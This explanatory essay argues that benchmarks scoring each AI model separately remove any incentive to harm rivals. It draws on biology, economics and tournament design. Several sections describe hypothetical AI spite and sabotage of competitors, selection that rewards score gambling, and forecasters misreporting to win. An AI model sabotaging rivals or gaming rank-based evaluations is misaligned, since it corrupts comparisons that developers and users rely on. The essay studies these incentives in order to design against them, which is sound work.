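# Why separately scored benchmarks give AI models no way to harm their rivals, and where that isolation leaks

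## How a fixed test scores a model, and what harming a rival would mean

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking the answers, so that anyone can compare models by running them on it. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are often exam questions. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces the method to a few rules: developers may do anything they like with the training data, the test data stay separate, and results on the test data decide the ranking. Developers then compete for the top places.

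Competition between AI models worries some safety researchers because a model can sometimes win by making the others do worse, and developers who keep the winners may end up keeping models disposed to harm others. Most benchmarks seem to leave little room for this because each model answers a fixed set of questions alone and is scored only on its own answers (separate scoring). Nothing a model does during its own test changes another model's score. The argument concludes that competition on such tests rewards models for doing well, but never for harming competitors.

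### The five stages of a benchmark result

GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is typical of many tests of this type. Producing a result on it takes five stages, starting with the choice of questions. The test has 198 questions with four options each, the hardest part of a larger set called GPQA. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page that experts with PhDs reach 65% on these questions, while skilled non-experts reach only 34% even with web access. The questions and options are the same for every model.

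In the second stage, developers train their models, largely on text from the internet. Evaluators neither know nor control what a model was trained on, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay points out, and a weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because its training happened to include material close to the test.

A program sends the model one question at a time, along with the four options and a short instruction, such as to end with the letter of the chosen answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, keeps its settings consistent across models and runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times to average out chance. The model does not see what other models answered, and nothing it writes reaches them.

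In the fourth stage, scoring, a simple program picks out the letter and compares it with the answer key, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. A badly formatted answer counts as wrong, so Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, less than the 25% that blind guessing would earn. Other details of the set-up can matter as much. Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributes the gap to different settings. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the prompt and the sampling settings moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, though on a test of only 198 questions chance alone could explain that spread. Faults at the companies that host the models, such as cut-off responses, also lowered some scores. Benchmark scores are therefore fairly rough, but none of these effects depends on how a rival model answers.

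Finally, the evaluators publish the result, and people act on it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first and second on GPQA Diamond, with 96.3% and 96.1% under two settings, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 95.3%. Company heads quote figures like these to shareholders. But good results do not guarantee a reward. In August 2026, South Korea's government dropped the startup Motif Technologies from a state-backed project to build a national AI model, even though Motif had done well on global benchmarks (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026).

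### Score, rank and reward

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take a test of 100 questions. A answers 80 correctly, B 75 and C 60. Those numbers are their scores, and their ranks are first, second and third. Suppose also that a sponsor grants computing power to whichever model comes first. The grant is a reward, a term that also covers money, customers and attention.

B, or the company behind it, could leave A worse off in several ways, and they differ in what happens to A's score:

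| What happens | A's score | A's rank | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 80 | first | full grant |
| B interferes with A's test and spoils ten of its answers | 70 | second | none |
| B improves and answers 84 questions correctly | 80 | second | none |
| B's developer persuades the sponsor to halve the grant | 80 | first | half the grant |

Only the interference damages A's performance. When B improves to 84, A loses its first place and its grant while answering exactly as well as before. This is ordinary competition, and it benefits the people who use the models. The lobbying halves A's reward without changing its score or rank. In everyday speech, people could say "B harmed A" in all three cases, which is one reason why people arguing about competition between AI models so easily misunderstand each other.

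Rank needs separate treatment because readers of a benchmark often rely on it. According to the Max Planck Institute essay, models keep much the same order from one image-recognition test to another, even where their accuracy changes. The order has proved less stable for language models, which usually face many tests at once. On popular benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders even though the leaders' answers stay the same.

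The claim about separate scoring is that, while models answer and graders mark, no model has a channel for lowering a rival's score. A channel is any route by which one party's action changes another party's score, rank or reward. This claim is narrower than "benchmarks give no reason to harm rivals". It doesn't rule out B overtaking A, someone tampering with the choice of questions or a rival's training data, or a fight over the grant once the results are out. Whether the model or its developer does the harm is a separate question.

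### Selection among models

Besides publicizing benchmark scores, developers use them to decide what to build next. They keep, copy and build on the models and training methods that score well, and drop the rest. This is selection much like a plant breeder's, and it happens within companies as well as between them.

A developer choosing between two collections of training text, for instance, can train a small model on each, give both models the same benchmark, and use the higher scorer's text to train the large, expensive model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this shortcut with 25 collections and models of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured how often the small and large models' scores put a pair of collections in the same order. The shortcut worked best on benchmarks where the models' scores were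 widely spread compared with the random variation in a single model's score late in training.

How a test is scored can affect the ranking as much as the models do. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used two set-ups to score six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One difference between the set-ups was whether the model sees the answer options. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other, and the text that ranked best under one set-up ranked worst under the other. A developer's choice of set-up could therefore decide which text they keep.

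*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates selection among coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. It starts with one agent and has it rewrite its own code while the underlying language model stays the same. Each new version takes a coding benchmark and, if it still works, joins an archive. The program then draws parents for the next versions from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the coding test SWE-bench, up from 20%. Each agent's score depended on its own solutions, but its chance of becoming a parent fell when others scored well, because all the agents competed for the same limited number of draws.

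This kind of selection favours any trait that raises the score, whether or not a developer intended it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model, in which an algorithm adjusts its parameters step by step, to the growth of a single organism, and compares the decisions of developers, customers and regulators to use, copy or ban finished models to the forces that determine which organisms survive. It also suggests that some human traits, such as spite towards outsiders, plausibly evolved under competition. AI systems could acquire similar traits, it suggests, if developers select them on performance relative to other agents, because one agent's loss is then another's gain.

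### Spite, and how selection could produce it

Spite ordinarily means harming another while making oneself worse off. Biologists define the loss more strictly. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) count an act as spiteful only if the actor lowers its own fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants, to lower the fitness of others. They class harm that directly benefits the actor as selfish. Spite in the biological sense is rare among animals. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary from psychological spite and reports that humans harm others at a loss to themselves surprisingly often.

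The most direct treatment of spite in AI systems is *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a September 2023 post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose work includes conflict between advanced AI systems. The post defines spite by motive. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate the preferences of others as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing someone purely to deter future wrongs.

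Macé and colleagues are concerned about spite in conflicts between powerful systems, and think it is worth preventing even if developers otherwise fail to give an AI the goals they intended. An agent that values its opponent's loss has less to lose from a destructive fight and more to gain from winning, so it has less reason to settle. Agents also generally try to preserve their goals, so a spiteful goal may persist where other features of behaviour would change.

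They describe four ways training could produce such a motive. First, others give way to an agent with a reputation for accepting heavy losses in a fight, so training may favour a spiteful goal that makes the agent's threats credible. Second, in some environments harming others raises an agent's chance of selection, so wanting to harm them becomes a good stand-in for wanting to succeed. Third, a model can learn spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit. Fourth, a tendency that made sense in training can generalise badly, as when a useful habit of deterrence turns into disproportionate revenge.

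To illustrate the direct route, Macé and colleagues imagine several agents in one environment and a trainer who selects the agent with the highest fitness, meaning here its performance on the tasks. Any agent can then improve its chances by reducing the fitness of the others. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example share an environment where they can interfere with one another, and the trainer keeps only the best. B sabotages A, which lowers B's own score from 75 to 73 and A's from 80 to 70, so the trainer keeps B. If the trainer had instead kept every model with at least 75 points, B would have survived by leaving A alone and lost its place through the sabotage.

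Patel and colleagues would presumably call B selfish, since the sabotage secures B's survival. Macé and colleagues worry that a system repeatedly rewarded in training for harming others may come to value the harm itself. They advise selecting on absolute performance, how well a model does by itself, rather than relative performance, how well it does compared with its competitors. They limit this advice to environments in which candidate models interact with one another.

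Absolute selection does not help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Macé and colleagues therefore also suggest replacing such games in training with tasks that teach the same skills. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models on hundreds of variants of two-player games, first on a larger model's games against itself and then by having each model play a copy of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9. These benchmarks measured reasoning, so the result is no evidence that the games made the model spiteful, but it does show that training on zero-sum games can produce good scores on separately scored tests.

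The argument that AI systems could become spiteful is mostly theoretical. Macé and colleagues argue from game theory and human psychology, report no experiment, and say they are not confident spite can be reduced in an AI whose goals have already gone wrong. On a fixed test, B answers its questions alone, so it cannot give up two of its own points to make A lose ten, and it has no opponent to intimidate. The other routes to spite they describe, imitation and bad generalisation, need no opponent, so a model could pick up spite from human text and still do very well on GPQA Diamond.

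## Why harming others cannot pay when scores are separate

A model can gain from harming a rival only if the two are compared and the harm lowers the rival's result. A fixed test ranks models against each other, but it scores each one separately, so nothing a model does on the test can lower a rival's score. The argument takes one line of arithmetic, and biologists and economists worked out most of it decades before anyone ranked language models, usually for cases where competitors can lower each other's results.

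### The arithmetic

Suppose N models compete, and developers keep the ones that do well compared with the rest. A model's relative standing is its own score minus the average score of the other N − 1 models. If a model scores 80 and its four rivals average 70, its relative standing is +10.

Now let this model do something that costs it c points and takes d points from one rival. Its own score falls by c. The rivals lose d points between them, so their average falls by d/(N − 1), which counts in the model's favour:

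change in standing = −c + d/(N − 1)

Suppose harming a rival lowers the attacker's score by 1 point and the victim's by 6. With five models, the average of the other four falls by 1.5, so the attacker gains 0.5 relative to that average even though its own score has dropped. With eleven models, the average of the other ten falls by only 0.6, so the attacker loses 0.4 relative to it. The attacker breaks even at seven models. Harm becomes less attractive as the number of models grows because the attacker takes the whole 1-point loss, while every model it left alone shares the benefit.

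This dilution disappears if the act hurts all the rivals at once. If each of them loses d points, their average falls by the full d, however many there are.

The formula assumes that developers compare each model with the average. If they keep only the winner, the choice of victim matters more. In the earlier example, B gave up 2 of its 75 points to lower the score of A, the leader, from 80 to 70. With three models, this raised B's standing by 3 and put it in first place. The same attack on C, in third place, would also have raised B's standing by 3 but left it second.

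Separate scoring sets d to zero in all these cases, so the change in standing is −c, which is never positive. The model cannot change its rivals' average, so it can raise its standing only by raising its own score.

Relative and absolute selection therefore favour the same model on a fixed test. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model, one scoring 80 and the other 79. On a fixed test, the first version's standing is one point higher, whoever the rivals are. In a shared environment with five models, the second version could come out ahead by lowering one rival's score by six points. On a fixed test, the second version can't rank higher either, because its rivals' scores don't change. Macé and colleagues' advice to select on absolute performance is therefore unnecessary there.

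The argument requires only that a model's behaviour during its test leaves the other scores unchanged and that developers select on those scores. It holds regardless of the models' goals or capabilities.

### Hamilton, Schaffer and the size of the population

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal might ever accept a loss if it caused another animal a bigger one. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) starts from this question. Hamilton already had a rule for when natural selection favours helping. A trait spreads if −C + RB is greater than zero, where C is what the actor loses, B is what the other animal gains, and R is their relatedness, meaning their genetic similarity compared with some reference group. Harm makes B negative, so harm that also hurts the actor can spread only if R is negative too.

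Hamilton found a negative R by using the whole population as the reference group, including the actor. Because an animal is identical to itself, including it raises the average similarity, and every other animal is then slightly less similar to it than average. Patel and colleagues show that its relatedness to the others is then −1/(N − 1), which is −1/4 in a population of five and close to zero in a population of a thousand. If the victim loses d, then B is −d and Hamilton's rule becomes −c + d/(N − 1) > 0. This is the same as the condition for harm to raise a model's standing, with offspring in place of points.

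Much of the later work in evolutionary game theory left this effect out because it assumed infinite populations. The field's central idea is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare newcomer can beat by behaving differently once everyone follows it. In an infinite population, the damage one newcomer does to the average is negligible. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the idea to finite populations and found that players following a stable strategy are "spiteful", meaning they act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

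Schaffer also let the size of the contest vary separately from the size of the population, which comes closer to the situation of models on a benchmark. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, uses this set-up. A population of N players splits into identical games of n players each. A player's actions affect only those in its own game, but everyone compares results with everyone else. If a player takes d from each of the others in its game, the average of its N − 1 competitors falls by d(n − 1)/(N − 1). For a population of 12, the share of the damage that counts in the attacker's favour is:

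| Players in each game | Share of d that counts |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

Ireland studies games with several players, but his formula still works when n, the number of players per game, is 1. This is how separate scoring works when twelve models each play their own one-player game and are then ranked together. The reward for harming others shrinks as the games get smaller, but disappears only when each model plays alone.

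Even a population of thousands of models doesn't protect any of them from harm if the comparisons are local. Morgan and Steiglitz show this with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth 1. Two doves share it and get ½ each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight, and the fight leaves each with −½.

If each type spreads according to its average payoff across an infinite population, the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Beyond that point, an extra hawk does worse than a dove because it meets too many other hawks. Morgan and Steiglitz then changed the rule so that success depended only on how each animal in a contest did relative to its opponent. A hawk always beats a dove under this rule, so hawks take over completely and each animal gets −½, whereas each would get ½ in a population of doves.

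Hawks took over even when the new rule was only partly applied. In simulations with 1,000 animals and slightly different payoffs, the standard rule produced 667 hawks. Giving the one-on-one comparison a weight of 0.1 raised that to 815, and at 0.2 the doves died out. N in the formula is therefore the number of competitors being compared, which is two in a one-on-one comparison, however many others exist.

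Even then, selection does not always favour spite. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) let the degree of spite evolve in Morgan and Steiglitz's model. Selection favoured no spite in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and maximum spite in another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

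### A market where hurting others does pay

Economists have studied the same effect in the Cournot market, where a few firms sell an identical product and each decides only how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price for all of them. Each firm's output therefore affects every other firm's earnings, whereas models on a fixed test have no such way to affect each other's scores.

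Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, ran such a market as an experiment with students in Barcelona. In the two-firm version the price was 414 minus 4 for every unit the two firms produced together, and each unit cost 174 to make. Each firm also received a fixed 146 points per round. From these figures one can work out what each firm earns:

| Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
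|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 1,946 | 1,946 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,746 | 1,746 |
| 21 | 20 | 1,742 | 1,666 |
| 30 | 20 | 1,346 | 946 |
| 30 | 30 | 146 | 146 |
| 31 | 30 | 22 | 26 |

When both firms produce 20 units, neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is the Nash equilibrium. If Firm 1 makes one more unit, it loses 4 points and Firm 2 loses 80. A firm that cares about profit would not do this, but one that cares about beating its competitor would, because it gains 76 points relative to the other firm. It would have reason to keep going until both firms produce 30. At that point the price only just covers the cost of another unit, and producing more hurts the firm that does it more than it hurts the other. The firms have lost nearly all their profit, though their customers get much lower prices.

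The students' choices depended heavily on how the experimenters paid them. When they were paid according to their own profit and had a clear table of profits, they produced an average of 18.19 units in the last two rounds, and nobody produced more than 22. In a separate session, only the student with the larger profit in each pair was paid, or both shared the money if they tied. Every student in that session produced 30 units in the last two rounds. The result is very clear, but it comes from a single control session with two-firm markets, where each student had only one rival and so harming that rival counted in full against the competition.

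In 1989 Schaffer applied his earlier result to firms and pointed out that a firm that fails to maximise its profit can still earn more than competitors that do, if its behaviour lowers their profits more than its own. When the most profitable firms survive, such a firm outlasts the others, even if nobody wants to beat the competition. *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) quotes him describing this as essentially Hamilton's theory of spite applied to economics.

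Vega Redondo turned the idea into a theorem about imitation in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997). Firms in his model tend to copy whatever has been successful and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all end up at the competitive output (30 in the Barcelona example), where each firm produces as if it had no influence on the price. Each time a firm experiments with producing more, it earns less than before but more than its competitors, so they copy it. Schipper extended the result beyond Cournot markets in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001) to a broad class of games, including some in which people draw on a shared resource.

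It makes a large difference whether firms learn from each other's results or only from their own. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, simulated firms with a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for good strategies by copying and altering the ones that have worked. According to Vallee and Yildizoglu, the firms moved to the competitive output when the program copied strategies from one firm to another, and to the Nash equilibrium when each firm learned only from its own results. Other economists suspected that the details of Vriend's program and his assumptions about costs had produced the contrast. Vallee and Yildizoglu then used a more general model and found that copying between firms cannot lead to the Nash equilibrium, while learning from one's own results can, under some conditions.

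It is less clear whether people imitate in this way. To make imitation as tempting as possible, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend made two versions of their market confusing and showed the most profitable output on screen after every round. Average output in the two-firm markets rose to about 23, well short of 30, and they concluded that the students rarely imitated one another. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (2010). They showed that Vega Redondo's theorem fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly, but competitive output still predicted their experimental results well.

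The psychology of imitation matters less for AI models, because developers deliberately copy and build on the best performers. The question is whether one model's behaviour can change another's result. In a Cournot market, one firm's behaviour changes its rivals' results through the price. In Ireland's version, that channel disappears when each market has only one firm. His formula for the stable mark-up over cost then reduces to the one for an ordinary monopolist, which maximises its own profit. The firms can still compare results and copy the most successful, but they can only learn from one another how to raise their own profits.

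### Is it spite or selfishness?

Patel and colleagues accept the arithmetic behind Hamilton's prediction for small populations but object to calling the harm spite. In their view, the term d/(N − 1) is the attacker's own share of the benefit from weaker competition. If that share is larger than what it loses by attacking, the attacker leaves more surviving offspring than it would have otherwise, so they consider the behaviour selfish.

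Patel and colleagues trace the confusion about spite to the choice of reference group. Hamilton included the actor in that group, so part of the actor's own gain looked like an effect of being unrelated to its victims. Patel and colleagues leave the actor out and compare the victims only with the animals it did not harm. If the actor picks its victims at random, they are on average as genetically similar to it as the bystanders are. Relatedness is then zero, and the harmful behavior can spread only if it benefits the actor directly. Spite in the strict sense requires the actor to single out less closely related animals, so that its closer relatives benefit from the weaker competition.

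Their main example is animals that hold larger territories than they need. Earlier biologists had explained these "super-territories" as spite, because they keep others away from food or space while also harming the owner. Patel and colleagues reworked the model and got exactly the same territory size, larger in small populations and smaller when extra territory harms the owner more, but they classified the behavior as extreme selfishness instead of spite. They also discuss male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig, and fight much harder when it contains few males. If the males don't distinguish relatives from strangers, this fighting is also extreme selfishness.

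If developers choose which models to keep by their standing, the attacker in the five-model example is selfish too, for the same reason as B in the earlier example. The distinction suggests a remedy, which is to make sure the attacker gains nothing from the harm. If that gain is the only reason harm spreads, removing it should stop the spread.

That would not be enough for strict spite, where the benefit goes to the attacker's relatives. A model could harm itself to hurt outsiders so that other models from the same company move up. On a fixed test, however, the outsiders lose no points, so the attacker's relatives gain nothing. The argument for separate scoring therefore holds whichever definition one uses.

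### Ranking entrants only against those they never play

To measure how well AI systems cooperate or bargain, researchers have to let them interact, which means each system can affect the others' results. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposes a way to run tournaments between AI systems without rewarding them for harming each other.

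Oesterheld starts from the usual format, in which people submit programs and every program plays every other. The best-known examples are the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ideally, organisers would pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, so that no entrant would care how many points an opponent earned. Oesterheld considers this impractical because it would pay people merely for entering, and because much of the reward is prestige, which organisers cannot award in proportion to points. So tournaments usually reward the top places. He notes that this can also encourage excessive risk-taking, but his main concern is spite.

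Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can occasionally take 100 points from its opponent, secretly and without losing any of its own. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. In the formula, c is 0 and d is 100, so with 40 entrants each attack raises the attacker's standing by 100/39, or about 2.6 points.

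His solution is to split the entrants at random into two groups, A and B. Every program in A plays every program in B, and none plays within its own group. The organisers then rank each group separately. A program in A can still take 100 points from an opponent in B, but this does not change its own standing because the two are not ranked together. Each program is isolated from the competitors in its own ranking, although it still interacts with other players, unlike on a fixed test. Oesterheld points to a similar remedy in academic peer review, where reviewers might mark down papers that compete with their own. Organisers can avoid this by sending reviewers only papers they are not competing against.

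Splitting the entrants makes the results less reliable. With 40 entrants, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39, so its score is a weaker guide to how good it is. This loss matters most in small tournaments, where the incentive to harm opponents is also strongest. With only two entrants, whatever one loses the other gains. In a large tournament, a random opponent is unlikely to be a serious rival for first place. But if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning, and they can recognise each other, each can again gain by harming the other when they meet. Oesterheld thinks the problem is minor in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments held so far, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. He expects complex games to offer more.

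A larger problem is that other people may ignore the two separate rankings. If the organisers publish the programs, anyone can run them all against each other and announce an overall winner. Even if the organisers publish only the scores, readers may treat the higher-scoring group winner as the overall champion. That comparison is reasonable when there are many entrants, because both winners faced a similar mix of opponents. If people care about the combined ranking, a program again gains by taking points from opponents in the other group.

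The organisers could publish only each program's distance from the top of its group. A careful reader might still work out the original scores by finding near-identical programs in both groups, such as one that always betrays its opponent. Publishing only the order would hide more, but then nobody could tell a close second from a distant one. When a benchmark scores models separately, anyone can merge, re-sort or republish the scores without giving models a reason to harm each other during the test, because no model can change another's score.

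### "Not rewarded" does not mean "selected against"

A harmful act that uses resources and achieves nothing lowers a model's score, so selection on scores works against it. For example, a model that used part of its answer to try to sabotage rivals it could not reach would do worse than one that answered the question.

A model can, however, have a disposition to harm without acting on it. On a science test with four options per question, a spiteful model has no one to harm, so it picks the answer it rates most likely to be correct, as any other model would. Its spite brings it no loss and no gain, so c and d are both zero and its standing does not change. Selection on the score therefore neither favors nor disfavors the disposition.

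The three cases are easy to compare if the act costs 1 point and takes 6 from one rival, and each model appears in a ranking of five:

| Setting | What the spiteful model does | Change in its standing |
|---|---|---|
| All five interact | Harms a competitor in its ranking | +0.5 |
| Split tournament | Harms an opponent outside its ranking | −1 |
| Separate scoring | Answers the questions | 0 |

The split tournament has an advantage over the fixed test here because its entrants can be spiteful, and those that lower their own scores to harm others fall behind in their own group. If the tournament feeds into decisions about which models to keep, this kind of spite should become rarer. Oesterheld's free attack would escape this pressure, since a program that uses it loses nothing and keeps its place. To discourage free attacks, organisers would have to penalise them directly.

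Separate scoring therefore removes one reason for models to become spiteful, but it doesn't change any spite they learned in other ways, such as by imitating people.

Selection on separate scores could even spread spite toward rivals if the spite came with something useful. Suppose a training method added five points to a model's score but also made it want opponents to lose. A developer who compared it with an otherwise identical model on a fixed test would see only the five points, and would keep the spiteful model.

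## What rank-based rewards favour even when no one can be harmed

If no model can lower a rival's score and developers compare each model's average score with the average of its rivals, competition on a benchmark selects only for absolute performance, and the best model should win. When the reward depends on rank, especially when only first place is rewarded, an unpredictable score can also help a model, and so can training for the test itself.

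### A worse model with a better chance of winning

Suppose the leading model's score has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of its results fall between 89 and 91. A challenger's developer can choose between two training methods. The safe method gives a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 1, and the risky one gives a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. Assume the scores follow a bell curve and the two models' scores are independent.

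With the safe method, the challenger trails by 2 points on average, and the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. To win, it needs more than 1.41 standard deviations of good luck, which it gets about 8% of the time. With the risky method, it trails by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is √(1² + 4²), or 4.12. It then needs only 0.73 standard deviations of good luck, so it wins about 23% of the time. The safe method is better for the developer if a sponsor pays by the point, but the risky method is better if the sponsor pays only for first place, even though it makes the model worse on average.

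A leader, by contrast, can benefit from a less variable score, even if its mean falls slightly. Suppose its score has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 4, while its rival's has a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 1. The leader wins 77% of the time. With a steadier method that has a mean of 89.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it would win 96% of the time.

Developers can also make several attempts and submit the best one. These are the challenger's chances against a leader (mean 90, standard deviation 1) that makes a single attempt:

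| Challenger's method | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 88, standard deviation 1 | 8% | 34% |
| Mean 87, standard deviation 4 | 23% | 90% |

Even if the leader also submits its best of ten, it will average about 91.5 and the risky challenger about 93.2. A company gets the same kind of advantage when it privately tests many variants of a model on a voting leaderboard and publishes only the best.

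How much this matters depends on where the variation comes from. If the risky method is a research gamble that occasionally produces a much better model, the winning model really is better than the leader, and users benefit. If the ten attempts are ten runs of the same model, the developer has selected for luck, and the advantage will vanish when someone reruns the test.

### What forecasting competitions show

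In his Cooperative AI Foundation article on tournaments, Oesterheld gives an extreme example of gambling for rank. One program has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores 0 and comes last. Another reliably scores 90 and finishes somewhere between tenth and twentieth. The second program is far better on average, but the first is the better entry if only the top three win anything. Oesterheld also worries that publishing the ranking without the scores would make gambling more attractive, because a close second place would then earn less credit.

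Not all risk-taking in contests comes from the prize structure. In the theoretical model of *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), both contestants make the risky move when its average return is high enough, simply because it is a good investment.

The best evidence comes from forecasting competitions, which closely resemble fixed benchmarks because everyone answers the same questions, a formula scores each forecaster separately, and nobody can change anyone else's score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people forecasting a single event. One thinks it has an 80% chance of happening, and the other thinks 90%. If both report those probabilities, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely.

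The usual scoring formula is 1 − (y − x)², where y is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster thinks the event is 80% likely, she expects to score 0.84 with an honest forecast and 0.8175 with a forecast of 95%, but the higher forecast quadruples her chance of winning.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. They will then seem overconfident to anyone who takes their forecasts at face value, even if their private beliefs are accurate. People do choose their forecasts strategically in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues recount the case of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had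 modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) finds that the distortion from rank-based rewards is greater when there are fewer questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that it need not disappear, however many questions there are. In the paper's example, the best forecaster knows the true probabilities and is far ahead of rivals who know nothing, but she misreports, moving her forecasts towards theirs to protect her lead.

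In a small example, eleven independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, and an uninformed rival says 50% every time. If the informed forecaster honestly says 90%, she wins as long as at least eight events happen, which is 98.1% likely. If she says 70%, she needs only seven, and her chance of winning rises to 99.7%, although her average score per event falls from 0.91 to 0.87. The gain is tiny and shrinks as events are added, so the theorem matters more for whether forecasters will be honest than for who will win. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will stay close to the truth if each is unsure enough about how good the other is.

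A model could gamble in a similar way on an ordinary test with right and wrong answers. Suppose ten questions all depend on one disputed point, and the more popular view has a 60% chance of being right by the challenger's estimate. The leader will answer according to that view, and the challenger is 3 points behind on the rest of the test. If the challenger also follows the popular view, it is certain to finish 3 points behind. If it follows the opposing view on all ten questions, its expected score on them falls from 6 to 4, but it has a 40% chance of finishing 7 points ahead. To do this deliberately, the model would need information about roughly where it stood and how the leader would answer, and a normal test run provides neither.

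Selection can reward gambling even when no one has such knowledge or means to gamble. A developer who tries many training methods and keeps those that reach first place will keep the risky method in the earlier example nearly three times as often as the safe one.

The distortion starts when organisers turn differences in score into a single prize. Comparing rivals doesn't cause it. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposed paying each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others, which is the same as a model's relative standing in the earlier arithmetic. Since she can't affect the others' average, she does best by maximising her own expected score, which means being honest.

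Witkowski and colleagues avoid this problem with a lottery. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises with her own score and falls with the average of the others. In a two-person contest with scores of 0.99 and 0.96, the better forecaster would win only 51.5% of the time, so when there are many events they hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. They also proved that no competition without chance can always give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. A benchmark's organisers could hardly use such a lottery, because most of the reward for coming first is attention and customers, which come from other people.

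### Training for the test

Rank rewards also encourage developers to prepare their models for a particular test, for example by adding exam-style questions to the training text or choosing the mixture of text that does best on popular benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, since the actual test questions aren't in the training text, but it makes comparisons misleading.

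Researchers compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. For the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, both gaps shrank to about half a point. Memorised test questions probably don't explain this lead, because on two other benchmarks the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

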